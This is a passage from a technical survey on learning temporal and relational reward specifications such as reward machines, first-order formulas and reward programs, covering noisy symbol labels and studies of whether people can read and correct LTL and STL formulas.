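The agent learns a FORM from its own rewarded experience, not from demonstrations. The environment labels each run by whether it reached the goal, and the agent receives a reward of 1 if it did. At the start, the machine has no edges and the agent acts at random. After the agent's first success, ILASP, the rule learner that also found the traffic rules, searches for the machine with the fewest rules that accepts the successful runs and rejects the others.

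The first machine is usually wrong. For example, it may have a single edge that accepts any run containing the goal. The agent uses this machine until it accepts a run that failed or does not accept one that succeeded. ILASP adds that run to the examples and searches again. If the search space contains the correct machine, a finite number of these counterexamples is enough to find it. The program collects the names of objects and predicates from the runs, but someone still has to supply the function that produces these symbols.

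Successful demonstrations could replace the agent's successes, but the learner would still need failures to rule out a machine that accepts almost anything. The labelled examples that DISS generates could provide those failures.

Ardon and colleagues compared FORM with a method that also uses ILASP but learns ordinary reward machines. The table gives the time for the final search, which found the correct machine.

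| Task | FORM | Ordinary reward machine |
|---|---|---|
| Both yellow checkpoints, then the goal | 1.0 s | 16.3 s |
| A green checkpoint other than number 12, then the goal, without touching lava | 0.5 s | 0.6 s |
| A blue checkpoint, both yellow ones, number 7, then the goal | 12.8 s | none within an hour |

The quantifiers made little difference in the middle row, where the two machines have the same number of nodes. In the last row, the ordinary machine needs only two more nodes than the FORM and twice as many edges, but that was enough to make the search time out. The number of possible edges grows with the square of the number of nodes, and each edge can carry many different formulas.

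Ardon and colleagues train a separate agent for each node of the machine. Only the current node's agent acts, and all the agents whose nodes the run has visited share each reward equally. On the first task, a standard learning algorithm without a machine failed. A version with a recurrent neural network, which can remember earlier steps, learned quickly but did not find the best policy. Agents with a learned FORM found it almost as fast as agents given the correct machine from the start.

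Separate agents also help with transfer. Ardon and colleagues reused the FORM for two yellow checkpoints, unchanged, with four and six. The agent that walks to the goal needed no further training. The agent that visits the yellow checkpoints did need more, but it learned much faster starting from its old policy than from scratch. Transfer failed when a single policy covered the whole machine.

This advantage depends on knowing which agents to retrain. When Ardon and colleagues retrained all of them, the gain was moderate for four checkpoints and marginal for six. The behaviour therefore did not transfer perfectly, even though the reward did. The tests varied only the number of yellow checkpoints in one kind of grid.

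### Newer languages for such rewards

Several systems from 2025 and 2026 extend what a person can write in a temporal reward. *Do It for HER* (Olivieri, Gianola and colleagues, 2026) replaces the atomic propositions of LTL with first-order formulas about data. For example, the condition for picking up a box in a warehouse might be that the robot is within a given distance of the box, and that the box has the identifier H123 and weighs less than 10. The robot must first meet this condition and later reach a delivery point.

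The full version of this logic is undecidable. Olivieri and colleagues make it manageable by removing the operator that compares a variable's value now with its value at the next step. Every first-order formula then describes a single moment, so a program can replace each one with a proposition, build the usual automaton, and use an arithmetic solver to determine which propositions are true. As a result, a quantifier cannot track an object from one step to another. A formula can require that the robot picks up some light box and later delivers some box, but not that it delivers the same box.

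They tested hand-written formulas in simulated parking and robot-arm tasks. After each step, the agent updated its estimates for every automaton node, as with reward machines. It also used hindsight experience replay, which treats the state reached in a failed attempt as if it had been the goal. In one of the harder parking tasks, the agent learned a successful policy only when it used both methods.

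*Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language* (Donnelly, Ferrando and Belardinelli, 2025) does allow a reward to carry a value from one step to another. Its specifications are also written by a person. One stores the distance y of an agent's move north and then requires a move south by the same y. The same mechanism could store a box's identifier and check it on delivery. Because there may be no limit on the number of stored values, the corresponding machine can have infinitely many nodes, which rules out a table with one row per node.

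Krug and Neider (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines*, learn the machine, but again from observed rewards. The machine's edges have conditions on the raw state, such as x ≥ 2 and x < 3. In their running example, an office robot receives rewards of 1, 2 and 10 for visiting three places in order. The learner starts with a one-node machine and compares its predicted rewards with the real ones. After each mismatch, a solver looks for the machine with the fewest nodes that correctly predicts the rewards in every mismatched run so far, and chooses the numerical boundaries in the edge conditions at the same time.

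Krug and Neider object that Ardon and colleagues tested FORM only in small, discrete environments, and that a FORM cannot find such boundaries itself. But Krug and Neider's own conditions refer to a fixed list of coordinates, so a machine that was learned with two checkpoints has no condition for a third.

*First-Order Representation Languages for Goal-Conditioned RL* (Ståhlberg and Geffner, 2025) uses goals that are relational but not temporal. When an agent misses the original goal, it still learns from the attempt by treating parts of that goal, or lifted versions of those parts, as easier goals. In the blocks world, on(a, b) could become "some block is on another". This automatically creates a sequence of increasingly difficult goals, and the agents learned general policies for large planning problems with rare rewards. However, the order comes from the training process, and each goal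 still describes a single state.

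## Where the predicates and propositions come from

Most methods for learning logical rewards need a person to write the code that decides when an atom such as yellow(X) is true. That person may leave out a symbol that the task depends on, and even with a complete set of symbols, the code can mislabel atoms when the sensor data is wrong. Shehab and colleagues can infer the labels together with the reward machine, but only from a demonstrator's exact action probabilities.

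### A missing symbol

Suppose the labelling function for the coloured grid detects water, lava and chargers, but not drying tiles. The robot then produces the trace ∅, {blue}, ∅, {yellow} whether it crosses a drying tile or a plain tile between the water and the charger. Every formula and every reward machine over these labels therefore gives the two runs the same reward. The demonstrations contain the run with the drying tile, so a learner that fits them must also accept the run in which the robot recharges while wet, however many demonstrations it is given.

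The learner may also find a substitute. If the detour to the drying tile always took at least four steps on the training map, "wait four steps between water and charger" fits every demonstration but fails on a map with a closer drying tile. The survey *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (2026) describes the same problem in rewards written as code, which can be precise in their own terms but misaligned with the intended behaviour if the available variables miss something important.

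Demonstrations sometimes contain evidence that a symbol is missing. For example, a robot next to a charger may turn away if it is wet and drive on if it is dry, even when the labels so far are identical. No machine over those labels can explain why the robot behaves differently in the same place after the same labels. An observer who also records the robot's position can therefore tell that the labels are inadequate, but still has to work out what to add.

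### A wrong label

If a reward depends only on the current state, a detection error affects the reward for one step. An automaton's current node also depends on earlier steps, so an error can put it in the wrong node and leave it there. If errors are independent and occur on 2% of steps, the chance of at least one in 50 steps is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%.

| Error rate per step | 10 steps | 50 steps | 200 steps |
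|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 18% | 64% | 98% |
| 0.5% | 5% | 22% | 63% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 18% |

Some detection errors are easier to recover from than others. In the key-and-door task, a robot whose sensor misses the key can step off the tile and try again. False detections are worse, because falsely detecting the key moves the automaton to "has key" and sends the robot to a door it cannot open, while falsely detecting lava ends the episode.

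Rare events make false detections especially common. Parac and colleagues give the example of an office grid with 108 cells, two of which contain a coffee machine. The robot's sensor is right 99% of the time, whether or not coffee is present. When it reports coffee, the probability that coffee is really there is

(0.99 × 2) / (0.99 × 2 + 0.01 × 106) = 0.65

because the 106 cells without coffee offer so many chances for a false alarm.

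Their method, Prob-IRM, therefore keeps a probability for every node instead of choosing one. After this report, the robot has the coffee with probability 0.65 and does not have it with probability 0.35, and the policy takes both numbers as input. The calculation treats each reading as new evidence, so if the robot bumps into a wall and stays in the same cell for two more steps, the probability that it has the coffee rises to 0.88 and then 0.96, although the robot has learned nothing new. Parac and colleagues report that this repeated counting had little effect in their experiments.

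### Learning a machine from noisy labels

Prob-IRM also learns the reward machine. It draws ten ordinary traces from each noisy one, including each event with a probability equal to its estimated probability. The rule learner ILASP then looks for the machine with the lowest total of rule length and penalties for misclassified traces. Frequent traces carry larger penalties, so an odd trace caused by a sensor error need not change the machine. Prob-IRM learns a new machine when the current one's classifications differ too much from what happened.

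The data come from the agent's own runs, not demonstrations, and the method assumes the agent knows for certain whether each run succeeded, failed or was left unfinished.

Parac and colleagues tested Prob-IRM on three tasks in the office grid and three in a continuous world of moving coloured balls. In the main tests, only the sensor for the first required event could be noisy (in one task, two sensors could), and 100%, 90% or 80% of its detections were correct. Prob-IRM performed nearly as well as agents given a correct hand-written machine in nearly all tests. It did worse on the longest office task at 80% because of one difficult set of maps. An earlier method that ignores noise did well on the office tasks with perfect sensors and much worse with noisy ones. A recurrent neural network never solved the office tasks reliably.

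The 80% setting is less noisy than it sounds. For a coffee machine in two of 108 cells, a sensor must be right on about 99.5% of steps for 80% of its detections to be correct. Performance still fell when the robot had to visit four places in order, and collapsed at five. The probability that a trace drawn from the noisy data keeps every genuine event is 0.8³ = 0.51 for three events and 0.8⁵ = 0.33 for five, and false alarms reduce both figures further.

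When every sensor used in the coffee task was noisy, the learned machine did better than the correct one. The correct machine has an edge directly from the start to success, for the case where the robot reaches the coffee and the office in the same step. Under noise, a little probability passes along this edge at every step, which can end the episode too early. The learned machine accumulated this probability more slowly. It is therefore adapted to these noisy sensors as well as to the task, and might be a worse choice for a robot with better sensors.

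### Learning symbols from rewards

Dewidar and Umili (2025), in *Fully Learnable Neural Reward Machines*, learn the symbols and the automaton together. A neural network turns each observation into a probability pₜ(j) for each symbol j. A matrix Tⱼ holds the probabilities of moving between nodes when symbol j occurs, and a matrix R links nodes to rewards. If the row vector qₜ holds the current probability of each node, then

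qₜ = Σⱼ pₜ(j) · qₜ₋₁ Tⱼ

and the predicted reward distribution is qₜR.

If the machine is certainly in "no key" and the network gives the key symbol a probability of 0.9, the machine is then in "has key" with probability 0.9. If the robot later receives the reward for opening the door, training adjusts the network and the matrices to predict this reward better. Every step of the calculation is smooth, so ordinary gradient descent can train all three parts at once. A temperature setting pushes the probabilities towards 0 or 1, making the result more like an ordinary automaton.

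The tests used eight temporal tasks, such as visiting two items in order while avoiding a third. The agent saw either its coordinates or a 64 × 64 image. Over five runs per task, the method generally earned more reward during training than a recurrent network, especially on tasks with something to avoid, where every violation produced an immediate penalty. Allowing 30 nodes instead of five made little difference. Dewidar and Umili gave the method the true number of symbols, which they acknowledge is unrealistic.

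They measured reward but not whether the symbols or nodes matched the true ones. A person still has to work out what each symbol means, as with the labels that Shehab and colleagues infer. The method also needs observed rewards, so it cannot learn from demonstrations alone.

### Symbols from video

Baert, Leroux and Simoens (2024), in *Reward Machine Inference for Robotic Manipulation*, obtain both the propositions and the reward machine from videos of demonstrations. The method relies on demonstrators passing through a task's sub-goals more often than through other states. An image network trained on ordinary photographs turns each frame into a list of numbers, and a clustering algorithm finds groups of similar frames. The frame nearest the centre of each group becomes a prototype, such as a picture of the red block in its final place.

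Each prototype defines one proposition and one node. The proposition is true when the current frame is close enough to the prototype. The machine then moves to the prototype's node if some demonstration contained the same transition. A potential-based reward encourages progress towards the last node without changing which behaviour is optimal.

The five tests were simulated tasks with two or three blocks, and a scripted expert provided between one and six demonstrations of each. The method found the correct machine every time, although Baert and colleagues tuned the clustering settings and the distance threshold separately for each task. They trained agents with the inferred machines and compared them with agents that had the correct machine and the exact position of every block. Learning curves were similar on most tasks, but on the three-block stacking task, the agents with exact positions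 reached a higher reward. In some runs, the inferred machine failed to detect a correctly placed block and stayed in the same node until the episode ended.

Because each picture has only one node, the machine cannot distinguish a first visit to an arrangement from a second, so it could not represent the patrol that passes through room B several times. The pictures also show particular blocks in particular places, so nothing in the machine is lifted. Placing three blocks in any order took six demonstrations, one for each way of going from one placed block to two. With five blocks, there are 30 ways to go from two placed blocks to three. Each demonstration shows one of them, so covering them all takes at least 30 demonstrations, whereas a "for all" formula would need a single edge.

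### Reward machines from a description

Language models can supply symbols that already have names. Early systems had these models write whole reward functions from a task description. *Weights or Skills?* (2026) describes Eureka, a 2023 system in which a language model writes reward code and revises it using statistics from training. Its rewards outperformed those of human experts on 83% of 29 simulated tasks. Eureka uses no demonstrations, and it needs some other measure of success to evaluate the candidate rewards. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites 2024 work by Zeng and colleagues that generates reward functions from video demonstrations. *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* describes ELEMENTAL, a 2025 system that combines IRL with feature functions written by a vision-language model.

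*ARM-FM* (Creus Castanver, Mohamed and colleagues, 2025) uses a foundation model to generate a reward machine from a written task description and a picture of the environment. The model also writes a Python labelling function for each event and a short instruction for each node, such as "pick up the blue key". The agent receives a numerical encoding of the current instruction, so what it learns about blue keys can help it with red ones. Because there are no demonstrations to test each draft against, a second model criticises it, and a person can do this instead.

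Agents using machines written by GPT-4o solved three long grid-world tasks that all the comparison methods failed. They also learned to mine a diamond in a game similar to Minecraft, a task that requires wood, stone and iron first. An agent trained on two tasks solved a new combination of their parts without further training. For 1,000 other tasks, smaller open models wrote the machines and another language model judged them. It rated the larger models' machines and labelling code correct more often, but no person checked its verdicts.

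People had to intervene on several tasks. One state machine had no transition for dropping the key, so it would have stayed in "has key" after the robot lost the key or after a false detection. Another gave too few intermediate rewards. On the robot-arm tasks, the sizes of the rewards led the agent to grasp an object without moving it to its destination, so a person rescaled them. Running recordings of successful demonstrations through a machine would be an easy additional test, but it would have exposed the missing transition only if a demonstrator had dropped the key.

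The intermediate rewards can change the optimal policy even if no cycle in the machine has a positive total reward and the goal's reward exceeds the sum of all rewards collected before it. Creus Castanver and colleagues argue that these two conditions are enough to preserve the optimal policy. Suppose, however, that the goal gives a reward of 1, an unnecessary key gives 0.1 and the discount factor is 0.99. A direct route of 10 steps has a discounted return of 0.90. A route of 15 steps that collects the key at step 5 has a return of 0.96, so the agent takes the detour. Potential-based rewards like those in the video method avoid this problem.

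### Reward programs from demonstrations

Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues (2025), in *GRACE*, use demonstrations as the input and have a language model write the reward as a Python program. The model sees some expert trajectories and no task description, although in tests with several tasks the program receives each task's instruction. An evolutionary search then improves the programs. In each round, the model receives a program together with states that it scored badly, and writes a corrected version. The search keeps the programs with the highest fitness,

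f(r) = E_expert[ log D(s) ] + E_negative[ log(1 − D(s)) ]

D(s) = exp r(s) / ( exp r(s) + π(a | s) )

The negative states come from a random agent and, in some tests, from an agent trained on the current reward. If the policy π chose the action with probability 0.25, a reward of 2 gives D = 0.97 and a reward of −3 gives D = 0.17. Fitness is therefore high when the program gives expert states high rewards and negative states low ones.

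The model can invent symbols as it writes a program. In one grid task, an early program counted the agent as successful when it was next to the target or when the target had disappeared. A later version required the target to be directly in front of the agent, which it computed from the agent's position and direction. The program for Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, only adds bonuses and penalties for numbered entries in the list of sensor values and contains no such concepts.

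With eight expert trajectories per task on 20 grid tasks, the programs scored every expert state in the held-out data above every negative state. Sapora and colleagues then trained agents on the learned rewards. The table gives success rates for some of the tasks. GAIL, an established neural-network imitation method, used 2,000 expert trajectories per task.

| Task | True reward | GRACE | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|
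| Go to the red ball | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.35 |
| Open two doors in order | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.37 |
| Open a door in a given location | 0.39 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| Open the door that matches the key (new) | 0.79 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Place an object between two others (new) | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Swap two balls between rooms (new) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The learned reward can do better than the true one because the true reward is given only for success, while the learned program can also reward progress. Sapora and colleagues designed the three new tasks because the language model might have seen code for the public ones. The new tasks provide much weaker evidence for the method. Agents rarely or never solved two of them even with the true reward, and on the third the learned reward did less than half as well as the true one.

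The method also works on numerical and app-based tasks. On the four simulated robots, its rewards were competitive with those of neural methods, except on the humanoid, where GAIL did better with 200 trajectories. Sapora and colleagues suspect the language model processed the long lists of numbers poorly. For each of three clock tasks on Android phones, eight to twelve demonstrations were enough to separate the right screens from the wrong ones.

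Most failures on the grid tasks came from rewarding the wrong goal. In the two-door task, the search often produced a reward that ignored the order in which the doors had to be opened. Only the last state of each expert trajectory counted as a positive example in the grid tests, and a random agent rarely opens both doors in the wrong order, so a program that checks only whether both doors are open can score perfectly. Sapora and colleagues say that a relevant negative trajectory easily fixes such errors. Current language models are much stronger than GPT-4o, which wrote these programs, and would probably produce the intended order more often, but without such a trajectory the data would not confirm that the order was right.

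### What a program can express, and what it gives up

A program can loop over objects and store values between steps, so it can express rewards that are both relational and history-dependent. Sapora and colleagues' instructions to the model allow it to store information in the reward object, which starts afresh in each episode. The rule that every red block must come down before any blue one could look like this:

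```
class Reward:
    def __init__(self):
        self.broken = False

    def reward_fn(self, blocks):
        reds_down = all(b.down for b in blocks if b.red)
        blue_down = any(b.down for b in blocks if b.blue)
        if blue_down and not reds_down:
            self.broken = True
        all_down = all(b.down for b in blocks)
        return 1 if all_down and not self.broken else 0
```

Here "all" and "any" serve as "for all" and "there exists", and the variable "broken" is one bit of memory. The same program works for five blocks or fifteen. The agent also needs access to "broken", just as it needs access to the current node of a reward machine.

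This freedom removes several guarantees. An algorithm can check whether two finite automata accept the same traces by exploring every pair of nodes they can reach together, but no algorithm can decide, for every pair of programs, whether they always give the same reward. A SAT-based learner can prove that no smaller machine fits its data, whereas a language model's search only returns the best program it found. A program that keeps a growing list can make the product MDP infinite, as a counter or a stack can. A program's behaviour outside the examples is also hard to predict. For instance, the program GRACE produced for setting a timer defaults to one minute if it finds no duration in the instruction.

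Reward machines with generated labelling code fall in between, because the machine is finite but the code that supplies its inputs can do anything. L\*LM, by Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues, keeps more guarantees because its language model only answers questions about traces. The learned automaton is consistent with every labelled example provided at the start, and the system never has to run code that the model wrote. However, a person has to supply the propositions, and the automaton has no variables for objects.

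## Whether people can check and correct a learned specification

A person who reads a learned reward might notice a mistake that the demonstrations never exposed, such as the penalty for blocks on the floor in the reward tree for the stack task. This is a common argument for learning logic instead of a neural network, and the titles of the papers by Kasenberg and Scheutz and by Roy and colleagues include the word "interpretable". Few researchers have tested whether people can interpret the logic. For *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) searched for papers on temporal logic and interpretability from 2012 to 2022 and found 25 that claimed people could interpret formal specifications. Three cited social science in support, and none of the 25 asked anyone but its authors to interpret a formula.

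### Judging what a formula allows

Siu and colleagues ran such a test with 62 adults, who first read instructions and answered practice questions with feedback. Each participant saw a grid set up for capture the flag and a list of constraints in signal temporal logic (STL). The blue team wins if it brings a flag home and avoids the red players. For each of 30 cases, participants had to decide whether every plan that met the constraints would win, some would lose, or no plan could meet the constraints.

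Participants were right 45% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 20 points. A better baseline than the 33% expected from guessing among three answers is about 50%, the score for always answering "valid", since half the specifications were valid. Participants also tended to answer "valid", and were mostly right about valid constraints and mostly wrong about constraints that allowed a loss. Wrongly answering "valid" is the more dangerous error when checking a learned reward, because the checker approves a formula that permits failure.

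The constraints came as raw formulas, indented English text or decision trees. Participants preferred the text, but the format had no significant effect on accuracy, so unfamiliar symbols are unlikely to be the whole problem. Participants with more experience in formal methods scored slightly higher (rank correlation 0.28). However, the 13 participants who knew the field were as confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

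Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024), in a follow-up also titled *STL*, tried to improve these results by making people work through examples. Each of the 55 participants judged ten specifications as either "valid" or "invalid". Two groups had to draw trajectories before answering. They needed three winning trajectories that met the constraints to answer "valid", or one losing trajectory that met them to answer "invalid". For one of these groups, software rejected any trajectory that broke the constraints.

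| Group | Correct answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| No drawing required | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Drawing without feedback | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Drawing with feedback | 67% | 40 minutes |

All three groups did better than chance but did not differ significantly from one another. About 15 people per group may have been too few to detect a modest benefit.

The drawings suggest one reason for the errors. Three winning trajectories do not prove that a specification is valid, because a single losing one is enough to make it invalid. When a specification was invalid, participants who got it wrong were more likely to have drawn trajectories that met the constraints. They understood the constraints well enough to follow them, but had not found the case in which following them leads to a loss. One participant had the better strategy of imagining a robot that wanted to get caught and asking whether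 the constraints would stop it. Hurley and colleagues suggest that software could look for losing trajectories that meet the constraints and show them to the person.

### A misread "until"

These tasks are demanding because the reader has to consider every permitted plan. But people also misread single operators. In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) tested students from a university logic course and 29 researchers who already knew some LTL, and found that "until" was one of the main sources of trouble.

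The formula "motor until destination" requires the robot to reach the destination at some point and the motor to be on at every earlier step. Some people adopt a weak reading, in which the robot need not arrive as long as the motor stays on. Others adopt an exclusive reading, in which the motor must also be off on arrival.

| Trace | Correct meaning | Weak reading | Exclusive reading |
|---|---|---|---|
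| {motor}, {motor}, {destination} | true | true | true |
| {motor}, {motor}, {motor} | false | true | false |
| {motor}, {motor}, {motor, destination} | true | true | false |

Half the students in one round and nine of 11 in another showed the weak reading when they translated formulas into English, as did two of the researchers. The exclusive reading was less common, but everyday English encourages it. *Eventually, Understanding* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2026) compares two sentences. "The robot's motor is always on until it reaches the destination" suggests that the motor then stops, but "The robot won't leave the dock until its battery is full" does not suggest that the robot must leave as soon as the battery is full.

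Suppose the demonstrator wants the motor off on arrival, and the learner returns "motor until destination". A supervisor who takes "until" to mean that the motor must be off at the destination would approve the formula, but an agent that arrived with its motor running would get the full reward. The supervisor could catch the mistake by checking the last trace in the table.

Correcting a formula is harder than reading one. In the study by Greenman and colleagues, the researchers who were tested got 15% of their English descriptions of formulas wrong and 28% of the formulas they wrote. In the largest student group that answered the same kinds of question, the rates were 23% and 47%. A person who rewrites a learned formula to fix an error may therefore introduce another.

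Greenman, Prasad and colleagues, in *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, found the same order of difficulty in other groups. The table shows the share of wrong answers. The groups answered different questions, so it is safer to compare figures within a row than between rows.

| Group | Does this trace satisfy the formula? | Describe a formula | Write a formula |
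|---|---|---|---|
| Students on a course about finite-trace logic, 2023 | 2% | 16% | 21% |
| The same course, 2024 | 3% | 16% | 25% |
| Mostly researchers at a symposium on finite-trace logic | 8% | 20% | 34% |
| Beginners with only a textbook | 27% | 48% | 66% |
| The same beginners' course after a lecture, harder questions | 20% | 39% | 63% |

Finite traces cause further errors. If "next" is false at the last position, no finite trace that contains a red light can satisfy "always (red → next (¬red ∧ next red))", because every red step requires another one two steps later. The formula looks like a rule for a blinking light, and seven answers in the study missed that it rules out red entirely. Used as a reward, it would give the agent credit only for keeping the light off.

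### Choosing a trace to ask about

Since people judge single traces more reliably than formulas, a learner can ask them about traces on which the remaining candidates disagree. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* gives the example of a robot that picks up and delivers objects. Two candidates are:

- A: always (pickup → eventually next deliver)
- B: always (pickup → next (¬pickup until deliver))

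Both require a delivery at some step after every pickup. B also forbids a second pickup in between.

| Trace | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| {pickup}, {deliver} | true | true |
| {pickup}, {pickup} | false | false |
| {pickup}, {pickup}, {deliver} | true | false |

Asking about either of the first two traces would not help the learner choose between A and B, because any answer would keep both formulas or rule out both. The third trace distinguishes them, and no shorter trace does. The learner can ask whether the robot may pick up two objects in a row and then make a delivery. A "no" rules out A and a "yes" rules out B, and the person doesn't have to read either formula.

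The program uses formula progression to find a trace that satisfies one formula but not the other. It rewrites both formulas after each possible set of propositions and tries short traces before long ones. If it can show that no such trace exists, the formulas are equivalent, and it drops one without asking a question.

The learner begins with ten labelled traces and lists every formula that fits them, up to a size limit. It then compares its current hypothesis with the other candidates one by one, asking for labels on more traces. Each new label removes every candidate that disagrees with it, so a few can be enough even when the learner has generated millions of formulas. On 20 target formulas with unrestricted traces, the method needed 16.2 labels on average, including the first ten, and between 10 and 32 in individual runs. On 16 targets in simulated environments, where it asked only about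 traces that could occur there, it needed 12.5 on average. It found a formula equivalent to the target every time, at least on the traces that could occur.

These results depend on error-free answers, which came from a program that evaluated the true formula. One wrong answer removes the correct formula permanently. If a person has an independent 5% chance of mislabeling each trace, the chance of labeling 16 traces correctly is 0.95¹⁶, or 44%. The experiments also set the size limit to one more than the target's size, which a real user would not know. Raising the limit by one more increased the running time for the largest targets from about 9 seconds to 70.

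The method can also prompt for hints in ordinary language, such as "every pickup needs a delivery". Correct hints reduced the number of labels by up to 16%. When the program used incorrect hints to restrict its search, it found the target in only 54% to 74% of runs.

Another version, which usually needs fewer labels, compares the hypothesis with only three rivals before deciding whether to stop. In the simulated environments, this version ended with a wrong formula in 135 of 320 runs. Testing each of these formulas on up to 300 random runs exposed only 21 of them. The others disagreed with the target on at most 0.2% of random runs. An agent trained on the wrong formula could still produce these disagreements often, because it does not act at random. A distinguishing query finds such a disagreement directly, without relying on random runs.

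### Queries that the demonstrator acts out

*Active Task-Inference-Guided Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Memarian, Xu and colleagues, 2020) combines IRL with questions. The learner uses L*, the automaton-learning algorithm that Rens and colleagues applied to observed rewards. In the hardest test, an aerial vehicle succeeds only if it visits four types of region in the order 0, 1, 2, 3, 0.

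Each L* query tests whether a sequence of regions completes the task. The demonstrator carries out the sequence and reports the yes-or-no feedback from the environment. If the sequence succeeds, the demonstrator records several demonstrations of it. Once L* produces a candidate automaton, a neural network learns a reward on the product of the environment and the automaton by maximum-entropy IRL. If the resulting policy succeeds too rarely, the program searches simulated runs for a sequence that the automaton classifies wrongly, and L* resumes with that sequence.

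One early automaton accepted the correct route but also let the vehicle start again after a wrong turn. The method corrected such errors in at most three rounds. On ten new maps, its policies completed the hardest task 96% of the time, compared with 11% for IRL with one memory bit per region type and 0.3% for IRL without memory. The one-bit version did poorly because a single bit cannot distinguish the first visit to region 0 from the second.

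Memarian and colleagues give the number of rounds but not the number of questions. By our calculation, the textbook version of L* would require the demonstrator to attempt at least 139 different sequences. The automaton has seven nodes, and telling them apart takes six continuations. L* has to test these continuations after a sequence leading to each node and after every one-region extension of those sequences. The formula learner needed far fewer labels on its own targets, partly because it considers only short formulas.

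The demonstrator does not have to know the rule, but the environment must already recognise success, so the method is unsuitable when only a person can judge whether the robot did the right thing. Shehab and colleagues also choose informative histories for learning reward machines, but they ask for the demonstrator's action probabilities instead of a verdict.

### When people give the answers

Prasad and colleagues tested distinguishing queries on people with essentially no knowledge of LTL. In their tool, PICK, a language model turns a written description into several candidate formulas, and the user classifies traces on which two of the formulas disagree. For the study, they took the candidates from people's answers in the earlier research on misconceptions. The median participant classified 13 traces with nine candidates, 10 with seven and 8 with three.

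If every answer were correct, three traces would be enough to accept or reject each of three candidates. The extra questions can offer some protection against mistakes, but Prasad, Austen and colleagues warn that answering many questions, even simple ones, tires people and leads to more errors. They also report that classifying examples worked significantly better than choosing among the candidate expressions.

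People may also approve too many traces. Siu and colleagues reanalysed the data from *Little Tricky Logic* and found that participants had more trouble with traces that violated a formula than with traces that satisfied it. Those participants compared traces with a formula, whereas people answering a distinguishing query compare traces with what they want. The bias may be weaker in that case, but a learner that discards a formula after one answer has no protection against it.

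Even if a person answers every query correctly, the answers can only distinguish between the candidate specifications. If the delivery robot picks up one customer's box and delivers another's, and the only propositions are "pickup" and "deliver", the trace is the same as for a correct delivery, so no query can separate the two runs. A person who reads the formula could notice that it doesn't specify which box the robot delivers. But people overlook what seems obvious. In the box-packing study by Cuellar and colleagues, almost none of the participants mentioned that the objects go inside the box.

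Showing the teacher a video of the run instead of a list of propositions would help with this error. The teacher would reject delivery of the wrong box and accept delivery of the right one, so the learner would receive opposite labels for the same trace. No formula over the existing propositions could fit both labels, which would show that either a label is wrong or a symbol is missing.
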